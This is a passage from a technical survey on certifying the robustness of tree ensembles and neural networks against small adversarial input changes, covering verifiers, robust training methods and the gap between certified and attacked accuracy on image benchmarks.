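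Their tool, Veritas, builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the most promising one. It scores each partial combination by adding the values of the chosen leaves to an optimistic estimate for the remaining trees, which uses the worst leaf in each tree that still overlaps all the chosen leaves. In the two-tree example, the score starts at −2. Once Veritas has chosen the leaf x ≤ 4.5 in tree A, only the +2 leaf of tree B still overlaps, so the score rises to +1. Choosing the other leaf of A also gives +1. No combination can then be worse than +1, and completing either one gives the exact answer.

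The lowest estimate among the unfinished combinations is always a valid lower bound on the score, so Veritas can stop at any time. It can also finish some combinations early by giving the estimates less weight. Each finished combination corresponds to a real input, so the lowest score among them is an upper bound on the true minimum. Devos and colleagues found that Veritas reached exact answers more often than earlier methods, gave tighter bounds when it did not reach one, and was orders of magnitude faster.

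Silva, a tool by Ranzato and Zanella, uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. It starts with the box of permitted inputs and finds the leaves of the first tree that the box can reach. It handles a forest by stacking the trees, so that each leaf of one tree becomes the root of the next (*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, 2021). The box shrinks at every split, so Silva follows only combinations of leaves that can occur together. The stacked tree can still have an enormous number of leaves. If Silva reaches its time limit, it returns every class it hasn't yet ruled out, which is still a sound answer.

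Intervals are exact for trees whose splits test one feature, because cutting a box at a threshold leaves another box, though they are loose for neural networks. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), Silva is therefore sound and complete for these trees. On MNIST models with up to 150 trees of depth 10, Silva was generally faster than VoTE, an earlier tool that repeatedly refines an approximate answer.

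Silva covers only ℓ∞ attackers, a model that *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) describes as too limited to represent realistic threats. That paper instead writes the tree and the attacker together as one short program and analyses the program. This allows more varied attacks, but the analysis is no longer complete.

### How the time grows with the model

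In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) measured how verification time depends on ensemble size. They trained random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9 on tabular data, then solved the mixed-integer encoding with the open-source solver SCIP on one processor core. Verification time grew exponentially, or at least as a large polynomial, with both tree depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees made verification 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

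Verification time also depended on the dataset and the training method, not only on model size. In a second experiment, Gerlach and colleagues tuned eight training methods on each of six datasets and verified the resulting models. Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. On any one dataset, the slowest model took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Boosted models were roughly ten times faster to verify than most forests, but the tuned models also differed in size, which may explain part of the gap. Two fast methods for training robust forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

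The digit classifiers for 2 and 6 show how much the training method can matter. Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened model had 1,000 trees of depth 6, and the solver could not solve it in a day. Chen and colleagues trained another robust model of the same size for the same task, and the mixed-integer method solved it in an average of 92 seconds per image. Newer hardware and software may account for some of the difference, and Chen and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ distance. Even so, the number of trees alone does not predict whether an exact answer is feasible. Some researchers restrict the ensemble's structure to keep verification easy.

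### Sensitivity to chosen features

A lender may also want to know whether changing an applicant's age alone could ever alter a decision, whoever the applicant is. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as sensitive to a set of features if two inputs exist that differ only in those features, by any amount, and get different decisions. This is a global property, so the verifier has to search for both inputs.

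Some of these pairs matter more than others. In an example from Ahmad and colleagues, two trees decide whether to recommend a television show. Changing the third feature from 14 to 17 moves one input's score from −1.1 to 0.7, which flips a decision that was already uncertain. Changing the first feature from 6 to 8 moves another input's score from 10.1 to −9.9, so the model goes from near certainty in one class to near certainty in the other. Ahmad and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum confidence for both decisions.

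A single tree can be checked for sensitivity in polynomial time, but for ensembles the problem is NP-hard even with one chosen feature and trees of depth 3. The proof again encodes a 3-SAT formula as trees, then adds one tree that makes the total score negative whenever a new variable is false. Changing this variable can therefore alter the decision only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

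Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that the problem remains NP-hard even if every tree has only one split. Such a model sums a separate contribution from each feature. The chosen feature can flip the decision only if the other contributions bring the total close enough to zero. Finding a combination that does so can be as hard as subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

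In practice, solvers can handle large models. Ahmad and colleagues wrote the verification problem as linear inequalities over true-or-false variables and reported a roughly tenfold speedup over earlier tools. Varshney and colleagues used an improved mixed-integer encoding that scaled to 800 trees of depth 8 and covered models with more than two classes. They also required the two inputs to lie close to the training data, since a pair that resembles no real case is weak evidence of a problem.

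Naik and colleagues measure how common sensitivity is by counting sensitive regions, because a single sensitive pair doesn't show this. The thresholds divide the inputs into regions with constant scores, and a region is sensitive if changing the chosen features can move an input from it to a region with a very different score. Their tool, XCount, creates one subproblem for each permitted change and uses random sampling to avoid counting regions twice. In their tests, its estimate was guaranteed to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%.

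Counting is harder than finding one example. On models with 10 to 100 trees and depths of 3 to 6, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, while the next best tool solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 distinct thresholds. These tests allowed the chosen feature to cross only one threshold, whereas Ahmad and colleagues allow any change. A count of regions also doesn't measure the share of applicants affected, because some regions are tiny and many contain no real cases.

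### Glitches

Some changes of decision are legitimate, such as those at a cut-off grade, so Chandra and colleagues look for a more suspicious pattern. In what they call a glitch, the output changes and then changes back as one feature rises slightly, as happens in their breast-cancer model. The two-tree example would have a glitch if the model accepted only totals above 2, because it would reject x = 4.5, accept x = 5 and reject x = 5.6. The magnitude of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in the score, divided by the distance between the outer points. In this example, the magnitude is up to 3.

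Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch of at least a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The tool Vikriti makes three copies of the mixed-integer encoding, one for each point in the glitch, and requires the points to increase along one feature and agree on all the others. Chandra and colleagues, who built it, report that it handles most models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 and hundreds of features within about 90 minutes.

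Vikriti found a glitch of magnitude above 0.001 in less than eight minutes on 14 of 15 models. On the other model, this search timed out, but separate searches found glitches in more than 250 individual features. The threshold was very low, so these results do not mean that every model has a serious fault. Finding the largest glitch took longer, and five of the 15 searches reached the 5,000-second limit.

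Glitches can be much rarer than ordinary robustness violations. Chandra and colleagues found 258 robustness violations but only 34 glitches near the same 2,200 test points. On another model, they found 2,352 violations and no glitches near the test points. Nearly all of those violations were in places where the training data also contained both labels.

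## Can tree ensembles be built so that verification stays cheap?

Tree ensembles are hard to verify because an input change that leads to the worst leaf in one tree may rule out the worst leaf in another. Training can prevent such conflicts. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) defines large-spread ensembles, a restricted class of models in which these conflicts can't occur within the attacker's budget. A verifier can then check each tree separately and combine the results without losing precision.

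### Keeping thresholds apart

An ensemble is large-spread for a budget k if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. An attacker can move a feature from x to anywhere between x − k and x + k. This range has length 2k, so it can't contain thresholds from two trees. The attacker can therefore use each feature against at most one tree. Thresholds within one tree can be close together, because a single tree is easy to verify.

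In the two-tree example from the previous section, the thresholds are 4.5 and 5.5, which are far enough apart to meet the condition at a budget of 0.4. From x = 4.8, the attacker can reach any value from 4.4 to 5.2, a range that includes tree A's threshold but not tree B's. The worst values are −1 for A and +2 for B, and their sum, +1, is the true minimum. The condition fails at a budget of 1, which requires thresholds more than 2 apart. From x = 5, the attacker can cross either threshold but not both at once, so adding the worst values gives −2 instead of the true minimum of +1.

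An ℓ∞ budget limits each feature separately, so changing one feature leaves the full budget for the others. In a large-spread ensemble, the attacker can therefore send every tree to its worst reachable leaf at the same time. The minimum score is the sum of the trees' minimum values, which can be computed in time linear in the total number of nodes. The 2023 paper covered forests in which each tree casts one vote. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to boosted trees and introduced a verifier, CARVE-GBM.

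### When the trees share one budget

With ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance, the changes made to attack different trees count toward the same limit. If every tree has one vote, the attacker's best plan is to attack the trees that need the smallest changes until a majority is wrong. Boosted trees are harder because some attacks lower the score more than others. The attacker faces a version of the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each item is a leaf, its weight is the change needed to reach it, its value is the resulting drop in the score, and the attacker can choose at most one leaf per tree.

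Suppose the attacker may change four features. Attacking tree P takes three changes and lowers the score by 7. Attacking tree Q or R takes two changes and lowers the score by 4. P gives the largest drop per change, but attacking it leaves only one change, which is too few to attack another tree. Attacking both Q and R lowers the score by 8, so if the margin is 7.5, only that combination succeeds.

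CARVE-GBM finds the best combination by adding one tree at a time and recording the largest possible drop for each budget:

| Trees considered | 0 changes | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| P, Q | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| P, Q, R | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

For the last entry, the verifier compares two options. Leaving R unchanged keeps the 7 from the row above. Using two changes on R gives 4, plus the 4 that P and Q allow with the other two, for a total of 8.

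The running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of budget steps. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the verifier first multiplies the costs by a power of ten to turn them into whole numbers. It can round costs down and the budget up, so it may reject some robust inputs but never certifies one that is not robust. Each extra decimal place makes the table ten times wider, so the algorithm is only pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time grows with the size of the numbers and not just with their number of digits.

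For ℓ1, no verification algorithm is fast in every case unless P = NP. The proof encodes subset-sum using stumps, which are trees with a single split. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 6, each gets its own feature, which starts just above zero, and a stump that adds the number to the score once the feature exceeds that number. The decision flips if the score reaches a target G, and the ℓ1 budget is also G. Adding a number to the score uses almost exactly that much of the budget, so an attack succeeds only if some of the numbers add up to G. An attack exists for G = 8, which is 3 + 5, but not for G = 10. Verification is also NP-hard for ℓ2.

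Calzavara and colleagues state that verification is NP-hard for ℓ0 attacks too, but their own algorithm contradicts this unless P = NP. An ℓ0 budget never needs to exceed the number of features, so the algorithm's table stays small and it runs in polynomial time. Their hardness proof reduces from subset-sum and turns each number into a tree whose depth equals that number. Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, and the trees would then be too large to build in polynomial time.

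### What the restriction costs

Calzavara and colleagues first tried to build large-spread forests by selecting compatible trees from an ordinary forest, but any two trees had thresholds too close together. Their algorithm therefore also pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. With 101 trees, this reduced accuracy from 98% to 88% on a malware dataset and from 94% to 85% on web spam at the largest budgets. Training took up to half an hour and could fail.

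The boosted version avoids conflicts during training. Once a tree splits a feature at some threshold, later trees can't split that feature too close to it. The ℓ∞ models matched the accuracy of ordinary boosted models to the nearest percentage point, probably because each new tree can correct the errors of the earlier ones. The ℓ0 and ℓ1 models lost at most three points. The ℓ0 condition is especially strict, because no two trees may share a feature when an attacker can move any feature they change by any distance.

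The table compares CARVE-GBM on large-spread models with Silva, the abstract-interpretation tool, on ordinary ones. The tasks are telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), telling the digits 2 and 6 apart, and detecting web spam. The times are for 500 inputs and models of equal size. The robust shares for ordinary models come from separately tuned models and are given as ranges where Silva took more than ten seconds on some inputs.

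| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Silva, ordinary | CARVE-GBM, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 172 s | 12 s | 92–94% | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s | 47–89% | 88% |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s | 98% | 99% |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s | 75–95% | 97% |
| Web spam | 0.0004 | 216 s | 5 s | 82–98% | 97% |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s | 61–97% | 96% |

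On Fashion-MNIST and web spam, the restriction cuts verification time from up to an hour to a few seconds. On MNIST, these timings show no advantage, and Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation. However, Silva left a fifth of the inputs undecided at 0.03 for the separately tuned MNIST model, so that model was harder to verify.

These budgets are small. A change of 0.015 is about four of a pixel's 255 brightness steps, whereas other work on MNIST commonly uses a radius of 0.1 or 0.3. Larger budgets make the condition much stricter. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can use it at a budget of 0.015, five at 0.1 and two at 0.3. The experiments therefore do not show how accurate large-spread models would be at a radius of 0.1 or 0.3.

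All the tasks also had only two classes. With more than two, each class has its own trees and a verifier has to compare the scores of two classes, so the thresholds would have to be far enough apart across the trees of all classes.

### Training for robustness itself

A model that is easy to verify isn't necessarily robust. On Fashion-MNIST with an ℓ1 budget of 0.15, the ordinary model was robust on 72% of inputs and the large-spread model on 66%. Other training methods aim directly at robustness.

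The simplest approach is to add attacked inputs to the training data. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) did this for boosted trees, using copies altered by a random search, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. This defence comes without a proof of robustness, and accuracy under ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes, fell from 97.7% before retraining to 92.8% after it. The 97.7% was itself weak evidence of robustness, because attacks that follow slopes work poorly on trees anyway.

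Robust splitting changes how each tree grows. Ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the classes, even if many training points lie close to it. In an example from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), a split classifies 80% of points correctly, but an attacker can push every point to the wrong side. Robust splitting assumes that any point within ε of the threshold could land on either side, and scores the split by the worst outcome. Checking every combination of sides would take too long, since just 20 such points have over a million combinations.

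GROOT, from *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), avoids this search. Its score depends only on how many points of each class land on each side of a split, so it can directly calculate how many moved points would make the score worst. A parameter ρ limits the share of malicious points that can move. For malware, this limit reflects the expectation that only some authors will alter their code to evade detection.

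*Treant* (2019) also chooses the values in the new leaves to minimise the worst-case loss, assigning each point near the threshold to whichever leaf gives the larger loss. This requires a separate optimisation for each candidate split. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses a solver to optimise a whole tree at once instead of one split at a time, but only for single trees.

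Robust splitting makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't certify any input, so the trained forest still needs a general verifier. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) combines training with verification. For stumps, the verification is exact in ℓ∞. The verifier groups the stumps by feature, finds the lowest total that each feature can produce within the budget, and adds these minima. The two trees in the earlier example are stumps on the same feature, so this method finds the true minimum of +1 even at a budget of 1, where the trees are not large-spread. The running time is slightly more than linear in the number of stumps.

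For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein add up the worst value of each tree. This sum is exact for large-spread ensembles but only a lower bound for others. They fit each new tree to reduce the worst-case loss computed from the bound, and the bound is quite tight on the resulting models. Certified training has a similar effect on neural networks. Using all ten classes of each dataset, the method certified 87.5% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3, 76.8% of Fashion-MNIST images at 0.1 and 25.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST radii are about ten times the largest budgets in the large-spread experiments. On CIFAR-10, the best neural networks certify 35% to 40% of images.

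### Smoothing without sampling

Randomized smoothing gives good ℓ2 certificates for boosted stumps, which neither of the previous approaches does. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) showed in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* that stumps can be smoothed without the random sampling that neural networks require. Their method groups the stumps by feature. The noise is independent across features, so the groups' outputs are independent too, and the verifier can compute the exact distribution of their sum.

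Suppose three stumps on different features vote for the correct class with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under the noise. The first two are both correct with probability 0.72, and exactly one of them is correct with probability 0.26. In the second case the majority is correct only if the third stump is, so the total probability of a correct majority is 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.902. With σ = 0.5, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.65.

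The number of possible sums could grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method restricts leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 levels. Certifying about 2,000 MNIST digits with over 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds in total. The certificates are deterministic, and sample size doesn't limit the certified radius. The deployed model can also compute its vote exactly, so it never abstains because of sampling error.

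The method also works on data that mixes numbers with categories, such as a loan application with an income and an occupation. The verifier computes how much changing each category could lower the score, adds up the largest of these effects and shifts the distribution by the total. The certificate then holds for a stated ℓ2 change in the numbers together with a stated number of changed categories.

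The main limitation is that an ensemble of stumps can't model interactions between features. It adds a separate contribution from each feature, so the effect of income on the score can't depend on debt. Deeper trees can model interactions, but the outputs of trees that share features are no longer independent.

### Comparing the costs

Gerlach and colleagues compared several of these methods on accuracy, robustness and training time. The table shows median results for payment fraud at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.00015 and for radar signals (the Ionosphere dataset) at 0.04.

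| Training | Fraud: accuracy / robust | Fraud: training time | Radar: accuracy / robust | Radar: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% / 10% | 0.3 s | 92% / 83% | 0.15 s |
| Forest, robust splitting from 2019 | 76% / 73% | 2.2 s | 94% / 88% | 0.3 s |
| GROOT forest | 77% / 76% | 2.5 s | 94% / 92% | 0.5 s |
| Treant forest | timed out | – | 91% / 88% | 48 min |
| Provably robust boosted stumps | 78% / 78% | 47 min | 92% / 90% | 36 s |

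On the fraud data, GROOT came within two points of the provably robust stumps and trained about a thousand times faster. The radar test sets had only about 70 inputs, so the small differences there amount to one or two inputs. On three other datasets, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness came within two points of the best method, so special training is not always necessary. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can appear robust by mostly predicting the more common class.

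Their comparison doesn't include large-spread ensembles. They also write that no training method was designed for quick verification, which overlooks the 2023 work. Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining the large-spread condition with robust training, but have not tested it. GROOT forests would be a natural candidate because they are quick to train but slow to verify.

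## How far apart are certified and measured robustness, and why?

Training can make a model much easier to verify, but image classifiers still withstand attacks on far more inputs than researchers can prove safe. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the top network on a public leaderboard withstands strong attacks on about 74% of test images, while the best ReLU networks from certified training are provably robust on about 35%. Most of this difference arises because the networks that researchers can certify are less accurate and less robust than the ones they can only test with attacks. Weak verifiers account for very little of it.

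### What the verifier leaves undecided

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark in the 2026 verification competition shows how much a better verifier could add. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with an interval loss. Three use a standard seven-layer design, and three use a wider version. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first three columns of figures come from Ladner and colleagues.

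| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | Certified plus timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
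| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because every image it leaves out is either misclassified or has a counterexample. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, even though fewer of its images are certified.

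Speeding up the same search would probably settle few of these cases. Ren and colleagues' method cuts average running time by up to 30%, which would help about as much as raising the time limit from 1,000 to 1,400 seconds. The hardest images are more likely to need tighter bounds.

At 8/255, a perfect verifier would raise the standard network's certified accuracy only slightly, from 35.49% to at most 36.83%. For another 20% of the images, the network is correct but a counterexample exists, so no verifier could certify them.

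### The best result under attack

RobustBench is a leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with the AutoAttack suite and also records any stronger attacks found later. As of April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. The network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

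The network has 94 layers and, by extrapolation, about 365 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues give 267 million for a 70-layer network of the same width and 316 million for an 82-layer one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they added 300 million images from a generative model. Training used 500 million samples, counting repeats, of which about one in eight was real, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

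RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 ranking at 2/255, but a network that is robust around an image at 8/255 is also robust there at 2/255. If the attack result is accurate, the top network's robust accuracy at 2/255 is therefore between 73.7% and its clean accuracy of 93.7%. The best certified figure in the table for that radius is 66%.

### Where the 38 points come from

At 8/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 38.2 points below the leaderboard's top result. Two networks with intermediate results help divide this gap. The first is an adversarially trained network that De Palma used as a teacher, which has the same seven-layer design as the certified network. The second is a 34-layer network, the best RobustBench entry that uses neither extra nor generated images.

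| Network at 8/255 | Robust accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, certified training, proved | 35.49% | – |
| The same, if every undecided image is robust | 36.83% | 1.3 points |
| Seven layers, adversarial training, after attack | 41.62% | 4.8 points |
| 34 layers, no extra or generated images, after attack | 58.09% | 16.5 points |
| 94 layers, generated images, after attack | 73.71% | 15.6 points |

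On this division, proof difficulty accounts for about one point of the gap and the switch to certified training for about five. Larger networks, more data and better training recipes account for the other 32. The division is approximate because the networks come from different groups and the last three figures are upper bounds from attacks.

Larger certified networks would also not necessarily recover the 32 points. Adversarial training benefits greatly from scale, but there is little sign that interval-based training does. In Kaulen's benchmark, widening the network at 8/255 raised clean accuracy by half a point and lowered certified accuracy by almost one point. At 2/255, it more than doubled the number of timeouts. These are single training runs, and scores can vary with the random seed, but they show no large gain from width. Interval bounds also tend to loosen with depth, so a 94-layer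 network is a poor candidate for this kind of training.

Low clean accuracy also contributes to the gap. The certified network classifies only 57% of unaltered images correctly, so even if all of those correct predictions were robust, it would be more than 16 points below the top network's accuracy under attack.

### What certification costs the same network

De Palma's teacher and student models have the same design, so comparing them is the best available test of how much performance is lost to certified training itself. Certified accuracy here is measured on only the first 500 test images because verifying the teachers takes so long.

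| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean | After AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified (student) | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified (student) | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
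| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified (student) | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

At 8/255, the student loses 23 points of clean accuracy but only five points under attack. Certified training thus mainly reduces the share of images that a network classifies correctly but an attacker can make it misclassify. The loss is serious for anyone who rarely faces attacks and matters much less to someone who faces them constantly.

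At 2/255, the student's accuracy under attack is within three points of its teacher's. The student's certified accuracy is about six points below its accuracy under attack, so undecided images matter more at this radius than the accuracy lost through training. The reverse is true at 8/255.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but by less than certified training does. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained networks lost an average of 7.6 points. The seven-layer MTL-IBP network in Mao and colleagues' comparison lost 37 points.

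The five-point loss under attack may be specific to ReLU networks. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4% is about a point below the accuracy of De Palma's teacher under attack. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

### Do attacks overstate robustness?

Attack results sometimes overestimate true robust accuracy by a lot. The measured accuracy of one RobustBench entry fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under attacks transferred from a related network. Another entry fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the top network's layers, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation. Bunzel, who relied on the AutoAttack figures, still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model.

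Such corrections are uncommon on the leaderboard, where only four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 lost more than one point to a stronger attack. This is only weak evidence that the other figures are accurate, since many entries may never have been tested with an attack designed for them.

The gap between a network's attacked and certified accuracy limits how much the attack can overstate its robustness. RobustBench lists one network from certified training that scored 32.64% under attack. Its developers had proved 32.24%, so the attack overstated its robustness by at most 0.4 points. For De Palma's student networks at 8/255, the average gap was 1.4 points. Attacks are evidently close to exact on these networks, but this may not hold for networks without proofs, where counterexamples could be harder to find.

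Standard attacks can miss counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team's SoundnessBench consists of networks with counterexamples deliberately placed where methods such as PGD are unlikely to find them. There is no evidence that ordinary adversarial training produces such networks. Weak attacks could explain the whole gap at 8/255 only if they missed a counterexample for about half of the images on which the top network appears robust.

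### Does class overlap set a limit?

Some of the gap between certified accuracy and 100% may be unavoidable. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that overlap between classes limits what any certified classifier can achieve. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could have on a given distribution of inputs:

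β = E[1 − max_k P(class k | x)].

If a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, the best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time.

Requiring robustness can only raise the minimum possible error, called the Bayes error. A classifier that is robust around an image also classifies every randomly altered copy of it correctly. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly altered images, and Zhang and Sun prove that random alteration never reduces the Bayes error.

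Classes that don't overlap can still conflict in this way. Suppose an input is a single number, with one class spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 1.2 to 2.2. A threshold at 1.1 classifies every input correctly. But if an attacker can move inputs by 0.15, those above 0.95 in the first class and below 1.25 in the second can cross the threshold. These make up 5% of all inputs, and no other classifier leaves a smaller share vulnerable.

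Zhang and Sun calculate an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10. The published results they compare it with rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, but ReLU networks have reached these levels only at small radii such as 2/255. The standard network in Kaulen's benchmark is also just below the bound, at 66.04%.

The calculation depends on two strong assumptions. The first is about the distribution of images, which Zhang and Sun estimate by placing a smooth bump of probability on each known image and adding the bumps. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in a 3,072-dimensional space, so the estimated overlap depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

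The second is that an input counts as robust only if no point in its neighbourhood has an uncertain true label. Suppose two classes are far apart, but 1% of labels are wrong at random. Every input then has a slightly uncertain label, so the bound on robust accuracy is zero, while a good classifier would have a certified accuracy of 99% by the usual definition. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that certified accuracy as normally measured can exceed their stricter bound, and derive a second bound for that case.

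CIFAR-10 shows little sign of overlap between classes at these radii. The closest training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞, while neighbourhoods of radius 8/255 overlap only if their centres are within 0.063. A classifier that is correct and robust on every training image therefore exists, although there may still be ambiguous images elsewhere in the distribution.

The leaderboard is also hard to reconcile with the bound. Overlap between classes limits every classifier's robust accuracy, whether or not anyone can certify it, and the limit falls as the radius grows. If 67.49% were the true limit at 2/255, the top network's 73.71% at 8/255 would have to be more than six points too high.

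Bartoldson and colleagues tested more directly how often attacks make the original label wrong. Three members of their team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the top network. They judged that 727 of these, or 7.3% of the whole test set, no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those cases, most of the people chose the same class as the network. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be about 90%.

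That suggests a limit near 90% at 8/255, far above any certified result. The estimate is rough and comes from three people connected to the project. Changes of 2/255 are a quarter as large and should make labels ambiguous less often, but the study didn't test them.

The limit that class overlap places on robust accuracy is also weaker if a classifier only has to be right on most of a neighbourhood instead of all of it. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), the limit for this easier goal equals the limit for full robustness in a much smaller neighbourhood.

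### ℓ2 distance and tree ensembles

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is somewhat closer to measured robustness for ℓ2 changes than for ℓ∞ changes. Bunzel reports an average accuracy under attack of 76.4% for the 20 RobustBench networks at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier certifies 65.5% at that radius, or 86% of the average. At 8/255 in ℓ∞, the average under attack is 53.4%, and SortNet's certified accuracy is 76% of that. In both cases, the best networks under attack exceed the certified accuracy by more than the average does. The ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is also a milder threat than 8/255 in ℓ∞.

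The causes of the gap also differ by method. Randomized smoothing works with large pretrained models, so network size and data limit it much less than they limit certified training. Its main obstacles are the noise and the worst-case assumption behind the certificate. For Lipschitz networks, accuracy under attack was only 4 to 7 points higher than certified accuracy on the same network at the smaller radius of 36/255.

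For tree ensembles of moderate size, exact verification can close the gap, because certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy once the solver has decided every test input. On large ensembles the solver can run out of time, and the gap then consists entirely of undecided inputs. This is why Silva could only bound one web-spam model's robust accuracy between 61% and 97%.

### What would show that the gap is fundamental?

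The 67.49% bound is the easiest claim to test. Kaulen's standard network at 2/255 has 658 undecided images. If a better verifier proved 146 of them robust, certified accuracy would exceed the bound. This would show that the bound does not limit certified accuracy in the usual sense, but it would not refute the general point that overlapping classes impose some limit.

A scaling study of certified training would be more informative. Bartoldson and colleagues trained adversarial networks of many sizes and fitted the loss to a curve of the form

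L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. More parameters and data shrink the first two terms but leave E, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack. They estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times what their best network used, so this is a very long extrapolation.

Repeating the experiment with certified accuracy instead of attacked accuracy would show whether certified networks can also gain the 32 points from scale. If certified accuracy levelled off far below 90% for all designs, including interval training and Lipschitz networks, the obstacle would probably be certification itself, whereas a plateau only under interval training would mean the obstacle was that method. Current evidence is mixed. Extra width barely helped the MTL-IBP networks, but training on generated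 images raised a Lipschitz network's certified accuracy by almost eight points at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

Proofs for adversarially trained networks would show how much attacks overstate robustness. At 8/255, De Palma could prove nothing for the seven-layer teacher, and the leaderboard's networks are far larger. The TinyImageNet teacher at 1/255 is more promising because the verifier already certifies 17.4% of images, and attacks show that at most about 34% are robust. A verifier that could decide most of the images in between would show whether they are robust but hard to certify or have counterexamples that the attacks missed.

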